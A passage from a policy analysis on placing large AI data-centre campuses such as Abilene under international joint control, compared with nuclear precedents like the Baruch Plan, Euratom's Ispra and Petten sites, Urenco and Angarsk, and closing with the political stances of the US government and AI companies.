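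Baruch also added punishments that no great power could veto. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, leaving no time for a long debate. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than on immediate punishment.

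The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival proposal five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In the deadlock that followed, the Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and the United States would not give up its bombs without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. The Soviet delegation abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, objecting that it did not prohibit the bomb, and by early 1947 the plan was dead.

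The objection had some basis. Barnard and colleagues had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and Baruch offered that it would stop only once the control system was working. Other countries would have had to open their territory to uranium surveys while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better timetable. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. They also find that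 the American government had lost hope by mid-1946.

Nobody tried the Authority, so its failure to win agreement is weak evidence about whether international ownership would have worked, but better evidence about how the order of the steps affects agreement. If the United States kept using oversized campuses for its own purposes until a joint body was "fully effective", other states would have the same complaint as the Soviet delegation.

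### Whether the reasoning carries over to chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It cites analyses that find a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. It also points out that governments can control chips directly because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects.

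The comparison with nuclear technology fails on the question of who may lawfully own the material. In 1946, a ban on private uranium mines would have hurt few people. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies develop most AI and businesses everywhere already use it. No treaty could therefore give a joint body the sole legal right to own AI chips.

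A facility cap restores part of the advantage of the 1946 plan, because any site above the cap would be a violation unless the joint body ran it, whatever its owner said it was for. Smaller sites would be allowed but could train large models, so inspectors would still have to find out what their operators were doing.

Owning a nuclear plant in 1946 also did more to contain its product than owning an AI campus would today. Somebody has to carry plutonium out of a reactor site, and auditors can notice that some is missing. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so auditors would find nothing missing.

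AI chips have no good equivalent of denatured fuel either. The closest is probably slowing the network links between chips, so that the machines can run finished models but can't easily train large ones together. Barnard and colleagues thought a country would need about two or three years to turn the fuel from one denatured power reactor into a few bombs, but technicians could probably restore fast network links in days or weeks if they had the parts.

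The argument that running facilities builds expertise is at least as strong for AI as it was for nuclear physics. Training methods change from year to year, and the people who know them best work for the companies under inspection. A joint body that ran a frontier campus would learn those methods by using them, while an agency that only inspected would have to keep hiring people away from the industry.

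Later experience suggests that the 1946 consultants were too pessimistic about inspection itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that inspectors could check large-scale AI training if governments made certain preparations. The remaining problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority would then be "manageable", meaning that some nuclear inspection system had succeeded despite similar or greater difficulty.

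That conclusion depends heavily on the preparations, which are not complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the tools that international proposals rely on, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. None of them is yet reliable enough for governance. The survey includes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine limits on computation with chip registries and offline licensing. A foreign veto of that kind would be hard to enforce at Abilene today unless people on site carried it out.

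### Leaving large campuses in private hands

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft agreement would forbid the development of superintelligence, but it would require much less than a transfer of ownership. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a version for readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article V covers every connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. States would have 120 days to move these chips to sites they have declared to a new international agency. They would also have to give the agency a register of the chips, update it at least every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days in advance.

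Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. According to the commentary on If Anyone Builds It, large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners, as long as the national government and the agency monitored them. Oracle, for example, would keep its chips at Abilene. The machines could do work unrelated to AI or run old models.

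The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the draft's limits on training. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need the agency's approval, and anyone could do smaller ones. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A threshold below 16 would be very hard to enforce. According to the commentary, intelligence services should easily find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and would probably find those with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they would find those with 1,000.

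MIRI wants the chips kept in known locations because current chips have few built-in security features. According to the commentary, this is the only feasible option short of destroying them, and developing chips that inspectors could monitor remotely would take two to five years.

Abilene is easy to find, but monitoring what happens inside is much harder. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the whole campus could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 40 minutes. An operator hiding an illegal run could do the same number of operations on 1 per cent of the chips in under three days. Occasional visits would be useless against that, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring. It also allows the agency to slow the connections between chips and requires the operator to switch the machines off if the agency can't tell what they are doing.

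These powers go well beyond inspection and amount to a veto over certain uses. The rule about switching off could also leave much of Abilene idle if monitoring tools remain as weak as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds them. MIRI's own report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lists among the plan's other risks that verification could leak sensitive information, a concern similar to the one about industrial secrets in 1946.

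MIRI and the 1946 consultants reach different answers mainly because they have different goals. The consultants wanted the Authority to build reactors and stay ahead of every national programme, so it had to run plants. MIRI wants nobody to do the dangerous work, so its agency mostly needs the power to block it. The control needed over a converted campus would likewise depend on its purpose. A joint body that meant to train frontier models would need to operate the site or at least manage it. A veto and close monitoring might be enough if a company ran existing models there under agreed rules, and a campus held idle in reserve would need little more than guards and inspectors.

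### Euratom's title to nuclear material

One party can own property while another decides how to use it. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has had this arrangement since the 1950s. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns all special fissile materials subject to its safeguards, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Article 87 gives whoever has properly come into possession of the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption". The holder must respect safeguards, health and safety rules, and the right of Euratom's supply agency to buy material first.

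In practice, a power company with enriched uranium is in much the same position as an ordinary owner. Euratom records its own title to the fuel in a special account, but the company can burn the fuel, and under Article 89 it bears any loss in the fuel's value and keeps any gain. National law determines who owns the power station. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, Euratom's title to most such material on British territory ended, and ownership passed to the companies and public bodies that already had the right to use it.

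A similar title over chips would have some value. Oracle could no longer sell the chips at Abilene or offer them to a lender as its own property. If Oracle broke the conditions of use, the joint body could demand the chips back. A host government that seized the chips would be taking them from an international organisation, and several other governments would have a direct legal complaint. A treaty could also copy Article 89 and leave the company to bear the cost of chips going out of date.

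But OpenAI and Oracle would still decide what to run, because an unlimited right to use a data centre gives them most of the control over it. Barnard and colleagues planned a much stricter form of split ownership. Their Authority would keep title to the denatured fuel and lease it to national reactors whose designs it had approved, and the lease would give its staff a right of entry. Title to the chips would transfer some control if the company's right of use covered only approved jobs and ended if the company ran anything else. The joint body would then have a veto and a right to inspect, and the title would mainly help it enforce those powers.

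### Shares in companies instead of control over sites

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading ownership of the companies rather than transferring the sites. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government could still block dangerous products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders out.

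Bostrom's main argument is the practical one that company law and property rights already exist, whereas an international project would need a new treaty, a lot of public money and some way to stop a worldwide staff from stealing its secrets. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would also have a personal reason to defend the company against confiscation. Bostrom adds that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. Share ownership is also very unequal, but slightly less so by his rough calculation.

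Shares are a good offer for a government that fears missing out on the profits, but they do much less for one that fears a particular training run. Shareholders vote on directors and major decisions, but they don't see the schedule of computing jobs. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand, so a foreign state with a large stake might have little influence unless it could buy the thousand-vote shares. At Abilene, it would also have to choose between shares in Oracle and OpenAI.

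Bostrom accepts that rivals might continue their own projects even if they held shares. Open investment could make a host state's companies more willing to accept a joint body, but the company and the host government would keep the power to block a training run.

### Five questions about control

The name of an arrangement is a poor guide to how much control has moved. Five questions give a better idea:

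1. Who can start a run?
2. Who can stop one?
3. Who can copy the model weights?
4. Who can replace the operator?
5. Who can refuse an order from the host state?

Each answer should name whoever could do it in practice, with the passwords and staff they have. A legal right that depends on someone else's cooperation counts for less. The table applies the questions to two possible futures for Abilene. In one, an agency has the powers in MIRI's draft. In the other, a joint body has bought the land, buildings and chips and hired Oracle to run them for OpenAI under an ordinary commercial contract.

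| Question | Veto over certain uses | Joint ownership with a national operator |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | OpenAI, with the agency's approval above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | OpenAI, through Oracle |
| Stop a run | The agency can order a pause, which Oracle must carry out | OpenAI or Oracle; the joint body only as the contract allows |
| Copy the weights | OpenAI; the agency can demand copies from the runs it monitors | OpenAI, and possibly Oracle |
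| Replace the operator | Oracle, by selling or leasing out its machines | The joint body, when the contract allows |
| Refuse the host state | Nobody | Nobody, though the joint body could claim compensation |

Given these answers, a joint body that had paid roughly Abilene's capital cost of $31.2 billion would have less say over the next training run than an agency that had bought no chips. Its right to change the operator would matter over several years but not during a run that lasts a few weeks. To gain more control, it would need a contract that gave its own staff the administrators' credentials and let it dismiss Oracle immediately.

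Neither version amounts to conversion, because OpenAI would still choose the jobs. Full ownership and operation would give the joint body the first four powers but not the fifth, since the campus would still depend on Texan electricity and American police. Barnard and colleagues faced the same problem and did not expect any guard force to hold a plant against the country around it. They planned to spread the Authority's plants over many countries, so that seizing one would give a government no advantage over the others. A joint body whose only large campus was in Texas would have no such protection.

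## Learning from national nuclear sites that were handed over

Nuclear history offers closer precedents for conversion than CERN, which was built as a new laboratory. Around 1960, Italy and the Netherlands each handed over a national research site to Euratom. Ten years later, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands put their uranium enrichment programmes under joint political control. In 2007, Russia opened an enrichment centre in Siberia to foreign shareholders. In each case, officials had to decide who would own the site, who would run the machines and whose work would come first. A joint body taking over Abilene would face the same decisions.

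### Ispra

The 1957 treaty that created Euratom required a joint research centre but left its location open. *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land* (Gerlini, 2024) traces the resulting debate through the archives. Jules Guéron, the French chemist in charge of Euratom's research, wanted to take over an existing national laboratory. He expected this to save time and scarce technicians, and he thought a government that handed over a working laboratory was committing itself far more deeply than one that offered a vacant lot and promised to help. In July 1958 the Euratom Commission, the organisation's executive, agreed to look at existing sites first.

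Few governments were willing to hand a national nuclear site over to Euratom. Saclay, near Paris, was too large for Euratom's budget and too closely tied to the French weapons programme. Guéron tried to negotiate the transfer of Grenoble, but Charles de Gaulle, who disliked supranational institutions, had returned to power, and the French atomic energy commission broke off the talks. The West German authorities declined to give up Karlsruhe because they were having enough trouble making it a German institution. Guéron then accepted Ispra, near Lake Maggiore in northern Italy, because he had no better option.

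The Ispra nuclear centre was two years old and unfinished when Euratom agreed to take it over, and the Italian president had only just inaugurated it. Italy's national committee for nuclear research had bought an American reactor for the centre, and the site took up 40 per cent of the national nuclear budget.

Italy signed an agreement on 22 July 1959 that leased the Ispra centre and about 160 hectares of land to Euratom for 99 years. The rent was one "unit of account" a year, worth about one US dollar. The text is in Senato della Repubblica's *Approvazione ed esecuzione dell'Accordo fra il Governo italiano e la Commissione europea* (1960). The government told senators that Italy was gaining a European centre rather than giving Ispra away.

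Control was to move in stages over 30 months. Euratom's director would take office after six months, and the Commission would manage the site from the 181st day. Italian staff would operate the reactor for two more years. For at least four years, a committee with three members from each side would plan the reactor's experiments, with priority for the Italian programme. Euratom could take on an Italian employee of the centre only if both the employee and the Italian committee agreed.

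Italy contributed 15 million units of account up to the end of 1962, including 6 million for what already stood on the site. Euratom committed 40 million for equipment, buildings and running costs. Gerlini gives Euratom's investment as the smaller of the two, but the annex to the agreement clearly shows it was the larger. Italy owed 23 per cent of Euratom's research budget wherever Euratom spent it, so the government could argue that hosting the centre was a bargain.

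The handover was slow and untidy. Most Italian press articles opposed it, parliament did not ratify it until August 1960, and Euratom formally took over on 1 March 1961. According to Gerlini, the Italian staff who left for other centres took the furniture with them. Italy had promised 400 flats by May 1961, but many new arrivals had to live in hotels.

### Petten

Euratom also wanted a high-flux reactor, which tests materials by exposing them to an intense stream of neutrons. It planned to build its own, but according to *A brief history of European research* (1995), it decided in 1960 to use national reactors instead and took over the one the Dutch were completing at Petten.

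The agreement of 25 July 1961, published in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Europese Gemeenschap voor Atoomenergie*, 1961), runs for 99 years. It gave Euratom one long lease on the reactor and another on about 25 hectares of land, each for one guilder a year. The Dutch reactor centre, RCN, had to finish the reactor at its own expense, then operate it for four years after the transfer and protect Euratom from third-party claims during that time. Dutch experiments had priority in those years, and the Dutch government alone decided which experiments counted as Dutch.

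The parties valued the reactor at 7 million units of account and credited that sum to the Dutch side. The Dutch then had to pay at most 1 million of a further 11 million units of investment, and Euratom the rest. A host state could contribute an AI campus to a joint body in the same way, with the agreed value of the chips counting as its subscription.

Guéron called the former owner during such a transition a "privileged tenant". The arrangement made the transfers easier to accept, since Italian and Dutch scientists could continue their experiments. It also meant that the joint body spent its first years serving the host's programme.

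### How the members lost interest

Both transfers were legally effective, and the sites still exist. But within a few years the members could no longer agree on what the sites were for.

Guéron had foreseen part of the problem and thought that a country handing over an established centre should not open a new national one for at least five years without Euratom's approval. But in the two agreements, Italy confirmed that it would intensify its own nuclear research, and the Netherlands that it would expand its own. The Ispra transition was partly meant to keep Italian research going until other Italian centres opened. Each joint site therefore had a national competitor from the start, paid for by the same government.

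The national programmes also had much more money. *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (Communauté européenne, 1968), a summary of a Commission white paper, puts the members' contributions to Euratom's research at less than 12 per cent of their total spending on nuclear research. Over ten years they gave Euratom $650 million, about as much as they spent on their national programmes in 1967 alone. Euratom paid well but still struggled to recruit, because careers in the national laboratories seemed more secure.

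Ispra's main project was Orgel, a reactor that used heavy water and an organic cooling liquid. To avoid competing with its members, Euratom had chosen a design that none of them was developing, so none of their industries was waiting for it. By the time Euratom presented Orgel to manufacturers in October 1965, they had already invested in other types. Only one consortium answered the call for bids in 1967, and the members' ministers dropped the project in June 1969. *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971) reports that its technical prospects were good.

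Meanwhile the members quarrelled about money. Italy and the smaller countries wanted their contributions back as contracts and spending at home, a demand known as *juste retour*, or fair return. France accused Euratom of spreading its money over too many unimportant projects. *The European nuclear research crisis* (Gérard, 1969) reports that by late 1968 the French government wanted to continue only enough work to occupy 35 to 40 per cent of the staff at Euratom's research centres. Euratom's second five-year programme ended in 1967, and the members did not adopt another multi-year programme until February 1973.

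Ispra survived by changing what it researched, and its work now extends to self-driving delivery robots. The Joint Research Centre, as Euratom's laboratories are now called, describes Ispra as the third-largest European Commission site. The original reactor returned to Italy in 2019, when Sogin, the Italian state company that dismantles nuclear plants, took ownership of it.

The Petten reactor in the Netherlands still runs under the 1961 agreement, but most of Euratom's members have stopped paying for it. By 1969 only the Dutch and West German governments paid for its operation. The European Commission's *Adoption of the 2024-2027 high flux reactor supplementary research programme at Petten* (2025) estimates that the current programme will cost €26.8 million, all of it paid by the Netherlands and France. A Dutch company, NRG, has taken over day-to-day operation, as Nuclear Engineering International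 noted on the reactor's fortieth anniversary, and runs the reactor under a European lease.

A 99-year lease protected Euratom's right to be at Petten and Ispra, but it didn't guarantee that governments would support the work there. Ispra had decades to find new subjects because laboratories and land stay useful. A joint body running the AI campus at Abilene would have less time, because its chips would be old after five years of arguing about its programme.

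### Urenco

Gérard was also angry that two Euratom members, West Germany and the Netherlands, had just agreed in November 1968 to work on gas centrifuges with Britain, which was not a member. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the isotope that reactors need. Longer enrichment in the same kind of machine produces material for bombs.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each had a centrifuge programme. According to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the three countries agreed in March 1969 that each would build a pilot plant. The British chose Capenhurst, where they already enriched uranium by another method. West Germany would build its plant in the Netherlands for political reasons.

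The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971). The treaty provides for joint companies, in which each country has an equal interest, to build and run the plants commercially. The main company, Urenco, is an English limited company. The British and Dutch states each hold a third of it. The energy companies E.ON and RWE split the German holding equally, according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*.

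Urenco's managers run the plants. The governments supervise them through a Joint Committee, which has one representative from each country and makes every decision unanimously. The committee must approve the sites of major plants, exports of equipment and material, transfers of the technology to other countries, and changes in the ownership of the joint companies. It can also issue binding directives to the companies on these matters. The companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons.

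Because the committee's decisions must be unanimous, it has firm control over whatever needs permission in advance but much less over anything already under way. Any one government can withhold permission for a new plant or an export. But any one government can also block an order to halt something it favours on its own territory, even if the other two support the order. Negotiators who copied this model for an AI campus would therefore want large training runs to need permission before they start.

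Under Article III, the governments also gave up the right to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and may proceed alone only if they have not accepted within four months. Even then, it must offer the companies the results before using them. The ban covers only commercial work, so it did not affect Britain's military programme. It is still much stricter than anything in the Ispra or Petten agreements, under which the hosts promised to do more national research.

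Urenco's partner countries gave up some national control, since the Netherlands can't export the technology in its own plants without British and German consent. But the plants are on national soil and under national law, and the Joint Committee doesn't direct their daily work. Creating Urenco was also easier than converting existing national plants would have been, because the partners were mostly planning plants together and had little capacity to give up.

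The arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years and has grown. When the French company Areva bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business, a further treaty in 2005 gave France a role in supervising the technology, according to UK government documents. Urenco has since built a plant in New Mexico.

Urenco's great failure was the theft of its centrifuge designs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, took them home and used them for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. He later ran a network that sold the technology to other countries, as Bannink, of the Dutch documentation centre Laka, discusses in a history of Urenco. The Joint Committee's power to refuse export licences did not prevent the theft, because Khan took the designs without applying for a licence.

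The treaty's exit clause is worth copying. Any government may leave after ten years with one year's notice. If one does, the promises about weapons, the inspections and the secrecy rules stay in force until the parties agree on replacements. A state leaving an AI campus should likewise remain bound by the rules on any model weights it has seen.

### The 2005 expert study and Angarsk

Conversion became an official option for nuclear plants after Khan's network came to light. The IAEA convened an expert group under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of its inspection department. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), compared three arrangements: guaranteeing fuel supply without changing ownership, converting existing national plants, and building new joint ones. The group judged them mainly by whether they would keep material and technology out of weapons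 programmes and whether customers could depend on the supply.

Voluntary conversion was one of the five approaches the group suggested. It would not increase the number of plants in the world, and an international staff would make misuse harder to hide. Members could also pool their expertise. But governments would have to settle the existing owners' property rights and get several nationalities to manage one plant, and more people would learn how the technology worked.

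The last of these drawbacks and the main benefit both come from foreign staff understanding the work. A foreign engineer who knows enough to notice that somebody has reconfigured the centrifuges also knows a good deal about building them. An AI campus would have the same problem, since a delegate who can read the job schedule and the code well enough to recognise a forbidden training run can also learn how the company trains its models.

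Few governments acted on the idea of converting existing national plants to international or multinational control. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, list the schemes that governments and industry proposed in 2006 and 2007, most of which offered supply guarantees, fuel banks or new joint plants. Russia's plan for Angarsk, in southern Siberia, came closest to converting an existing plant.

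President Vladimir Putin announced in January 2006 that Russia would create international centres for nuclear fuel services. Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk* reports that a Russian and a Kazakh state company set up the first centre in September 2007 at an existing Russian enrichment site. Any country could join by signing a similar agreement with Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *International enrichment centre agreement signed*. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan* gives Kazakhstan's stake as 10 per cent. Armenia and Ukraine also took 10 per cent each, which left the Russian state nuclear industry with 70 per cent.

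The shares entitled their holders to enrichment services but gave them no access to the centrifuges. Russia chose this arrangement to offer a dependable supply while limiting the spread of the technology. *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015), published by the Russian state nuclear corporation Rosatom, adds that the centre holds a 120-ton reserve of low-enriched uranium, which Rosatom maintains at its own expense under IAEA inspection.

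So Russia kept full control of the plant. The centre's membership rules are international, but Russia owns the technology, runs the machines and outvotes everyone else. Rosatom still listed Ukraine as a member in June 2015, more than a year after Russia had annexed Crimea. By then Ukraine had no practical way to enforce its share in Siberia, whatever that share was worth in law.

The size of Kazakhstan's shareholding in the Uranium Enrichment Center, a separate company with a confusingly similar name, made little difference to its access to Russian enrichment. Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom and a Russian partner each owned half of the company. The company owned just over a quarter of a large enrichment plant at Novouralsk in the Urals, so Kazakhstan indirectly held about an eighth of the plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join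 venture with Russia* (2020) reports that Kazatomprom sold all but one of its shares that year. According to World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale*, the remaining share still guarantees Kazatomprom access to Russian enrichment services, so it is in effect a supply contract.

A similar share in Abilene would guarantee its holder computing time. But like the company shares Bostrom proposes, it would give the holder little say over training runs.

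### What the lasting arrangements had in common

The entries in this table describe the present position, except for Angarsk, where they describe the arrangement that Russia set up.

| Site | Who decides what it does | Who runs it day to day | What the other members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ispra | The European Commission, within programmes that the member governments approve | The Commission's own staff | A share in the research |
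| Petten | The European Commission, in a programme that the Netherlands and France pay for | A Dutch company | Use of the reactor if they help pay for it |
| Urenco | The company, within limits that three governments set | The company | A veto over new sites, exports and transfers of technology |
| Angarsk | The Russian state nuclear industry | The Russian state nuclear industry | Enrichment services |

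The most complete transfer of control was at Ispra, where the main project failed. Urenco's members gave up much less control but benefited much more. A complete transfer may still be necessary when the purpose is dangerous, but these cases give no reason to think it makes a joint body more likely to last.

Urenco and Ispra differed most in what their members could do on their own. Urenco's members had given up separate national programmes under Article III, so each needed the joint company to succeed, whereas Ispra's members could let the joint centre fail and continue their work at home. A facility cap would have part of Article III's effect, because no member could build an equally large campus of its own. But members could still run smaller national sites, and these could train very large models. Members would stay interested in the joint campus only if it did something they could not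 do, or had agreed not to do, at sites below the cap.

Steady demand helped too. Power companies buy enriched uranium every year, and hospitals use the medical isotopes that Petten produces, while Orgel had no customers. That counts in favour of a campus that runs existing models for public benefit, since hospitals and ministries would notice if it closed. A safety research campus, like Euratom, would depend on governments renewing its budget.

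The existing operators stayed on. RCN ran the Petten reactor through the transition, and Urenco grew out of the national programmes. At Ispra, Euratom brought in hundreds of new people within a year, and real research could not start until mid-1961.

The timing of these handovers is the least encouraging part of the record. Governments gave up sites that were new or still under construction. Ispra was unfinished, the Petten reactor was nearing completion, and Urenco's founders had only pilot plants. France did not hand over Saclay, its established nuclear research centre. AI campuses that break a cap would be finished, with tenants and working machines, so they would be more like Saclay than Ispra.

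These lessons come from four cases, and Urenco's three member states were military allies. The Baruch Plan would have tested whether rival powers could share nuclear plants, but it never came into force. Competition from other suppliers may also have done as much as the treaty to keep Urenco efficient.

### Where chips differ from reactors

The Petten reactor has been in use for more than sixty years, while companies usually write off AI servers over about five or six. If a joint body gave OpenAI four years of priority at Abilene, as Euratom gave the Dutch at Petten, most of the chips' useful life would be over before other members had an equal claim. The land, buildings and power connections would last much longer, so a long lease makes sense for them. For the chips, the founding agreement would need to specify who pays for replacements and whether they may be more powerful than the originals.

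Slow ratification would also do more harm with AI campuses than it did with Ispra. Nineteen months passed between the signing of the Ispra agreement and the formal handover. On the current trend, the capacity of the largest AI site would grow more than sixfold in that time. A cap would stop this growth only once it was in force, so governments would need an interim freeze from the day they signed.

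Model weights are also easier to steal than nuclear material. They resemble the centrifuge designs that Khan took, except that weights are a finished product. Khan's customers still had to build and run thousands of delicate machines, whereas someone with stolen weights could use them on any suitable cluster of chips. Euratom's openness to researchers from every member state would therefore be a poor precedent for a frontier campus.

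A joint body could leave an AI campus without decades of liability, because old chips need little more than removal and recycling. The Ispra reactor, by contrast, left behind a radioactive building. Italy and the Commission signed an agreement in 2009 for Italy to take it back, but the agreement did not enter into force until 2019.

AI campuses involve far more money than Ispra did. The Italian and Euratom commitments to Ispra came to 55 million units of account, or very roughly $600 million in today's money. Abilene cost about fifty times as much. Euratom's research spending over its first ten years would be around $7 billion today, less than a quarter of Abilene's capital cost. Euratom won Italy over by promising to spend nearly seven times the value of the existing site at Ispra. Promising the same multiple at Abilene would cost about $200 billion.

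Public ownership made the European transfers even simpler. The Ispra centre and the Petten reactor belonged to state bodies, so a government could lease them out for a token rent and explain the loss to its parliament. The United States could sign a treaty covering the Abilene campus, but Oracle owns the chips there, and its shareholders and lenders would not accept a token rent for them.

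## Winning the consent of host states and companies

Any one of several parties could block the conversion of the Abilene campus. The United States would have to join the treaty, which normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Oracle would have to give up its chips, OpenAI would have to give up its use of them, and lenders could object to the sale of any collateral. China has no veto over a site in Texas, but if it didn't sign the treaty, there might be no facility cap and therefore no reason to convert any site.

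Many of these parties called for some control over AI in 2026, but most meant slower development or supervision of companies by their own government. Neither gives foreigners a vote on what runs at a campus. A chief executive who would gladly slow down if every rival did the same may still fight to keep the company's data centres.

### The United States

The American government rejects international control of AI. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump dismissed any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in publicising such remarks, but the French agency AFP agrees on the substance in Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had offered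 other countries partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The US government also opposes AI oversight bodies that other countries might create without it. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that the White House planned to press G20 members before the December leaders' summit in Miami not to establish new ones. A group of states that began preparing a joint body to receive converted campuses would be defying the government that hosts most of those campuses.

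Trump was nearly as firm on slowing down. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". He was opposing new rules, not calling for a freeze. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this stance even with Xi's.

Trump has accepted a mild form of national oversight. At the end of September, he and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary standards called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promise internal controls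 that keep their models behaving as intended, and outside auditors are to check that the controls work.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks the commitment. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and need not publish the audit results. Trump also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but did not say who would sit on it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

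The Joint Commitment could still help somewhat with a later conversion. Once American auditors routinely read the logs at a campus, admitting an auditor from an allied country would be a smaller step than it is today, and a national board would give foreign governments somebody to negotiate with. But the commitment concerns how models behave and doesn't address the size or ownership of campuses. Trump also repeated his support for building more data centres on the same occasion, which is hard to reconcile with any facility cap.

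The administration mainly wants to stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for it on AI diplomacy, argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Conversion would end the United States' exclusive use of its largest machines and might reveal some secrets about how its companies train models. The loss would be greatest at a frontier campus and much smaller at one that only ran existing models.

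A government that expects to be overtaken has more reason to accept a cap than one that feels safely ahead. Bessent believes China is "probably many years behind" in chips, so he has little reason to trade the lead away. Strong evidence that the lead was shrinking could change his mind, but it could equally persuade Washington to build faster. Washington would find it harder to respond to a serious accident at an American company by building more. A change of government could also shift the US position. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and drafting a treaty could easily take that long, so his refusal may matter less than his successor's views.

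### Public stakes in AI companies

Some American politicians want the government or the public to own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public stakes in AI companies, and some in the Trump administration are also interested in the idea. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes it. The administration has made similar deals before. In 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

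National ownership could make a later handover simpler. Italy and the Netherlands were able to lease Ispra and Petten to Euratom for a token rent because state bodies owned them. A government that owned the chips at Abilene could likewise contribute them to a joint body without first buying out an unwilling company. Even a golden share might help if it covered the sale of chips and the choice of operator, since the government could agree by treaty to use its veto only as the joint body directed.

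A government stake would have to be in the company that owns the chips. Ten per cent of OpenAI would give Washington very little say over chips that belong to Oracle. The purpose of the stake also matters, because if the public received dividends from AI companies, voters would come to regard the campuses as theirs, and the opposition would certainly point this out if a president signed one over.

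The more serious danger is that a government with a stake in a campus would start using it for secret work. France kept Saclay out of Euratom's control partly because the site was closely tied to the French weapons programme. If an American campus took on a lot of military and intelligence work after a partial nationalisation, officials would resist a transfer for the same reason, and more stubbornly than Oracle's shareholders do now. A government that profits from a company also has less incentive to restrict it.

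These risks depend heavily on the law's original terms. Congress could allow the government to assign its rights to a treaty organisation, and could reserve part of the campus for civilian use. Adding such clauses later would be much harder, because the agencies using the machines would by then have a reason to object. The current proposals concern who in America should benefit from AI or supervise it, so support for them is weak evidence of support for international control.

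### China

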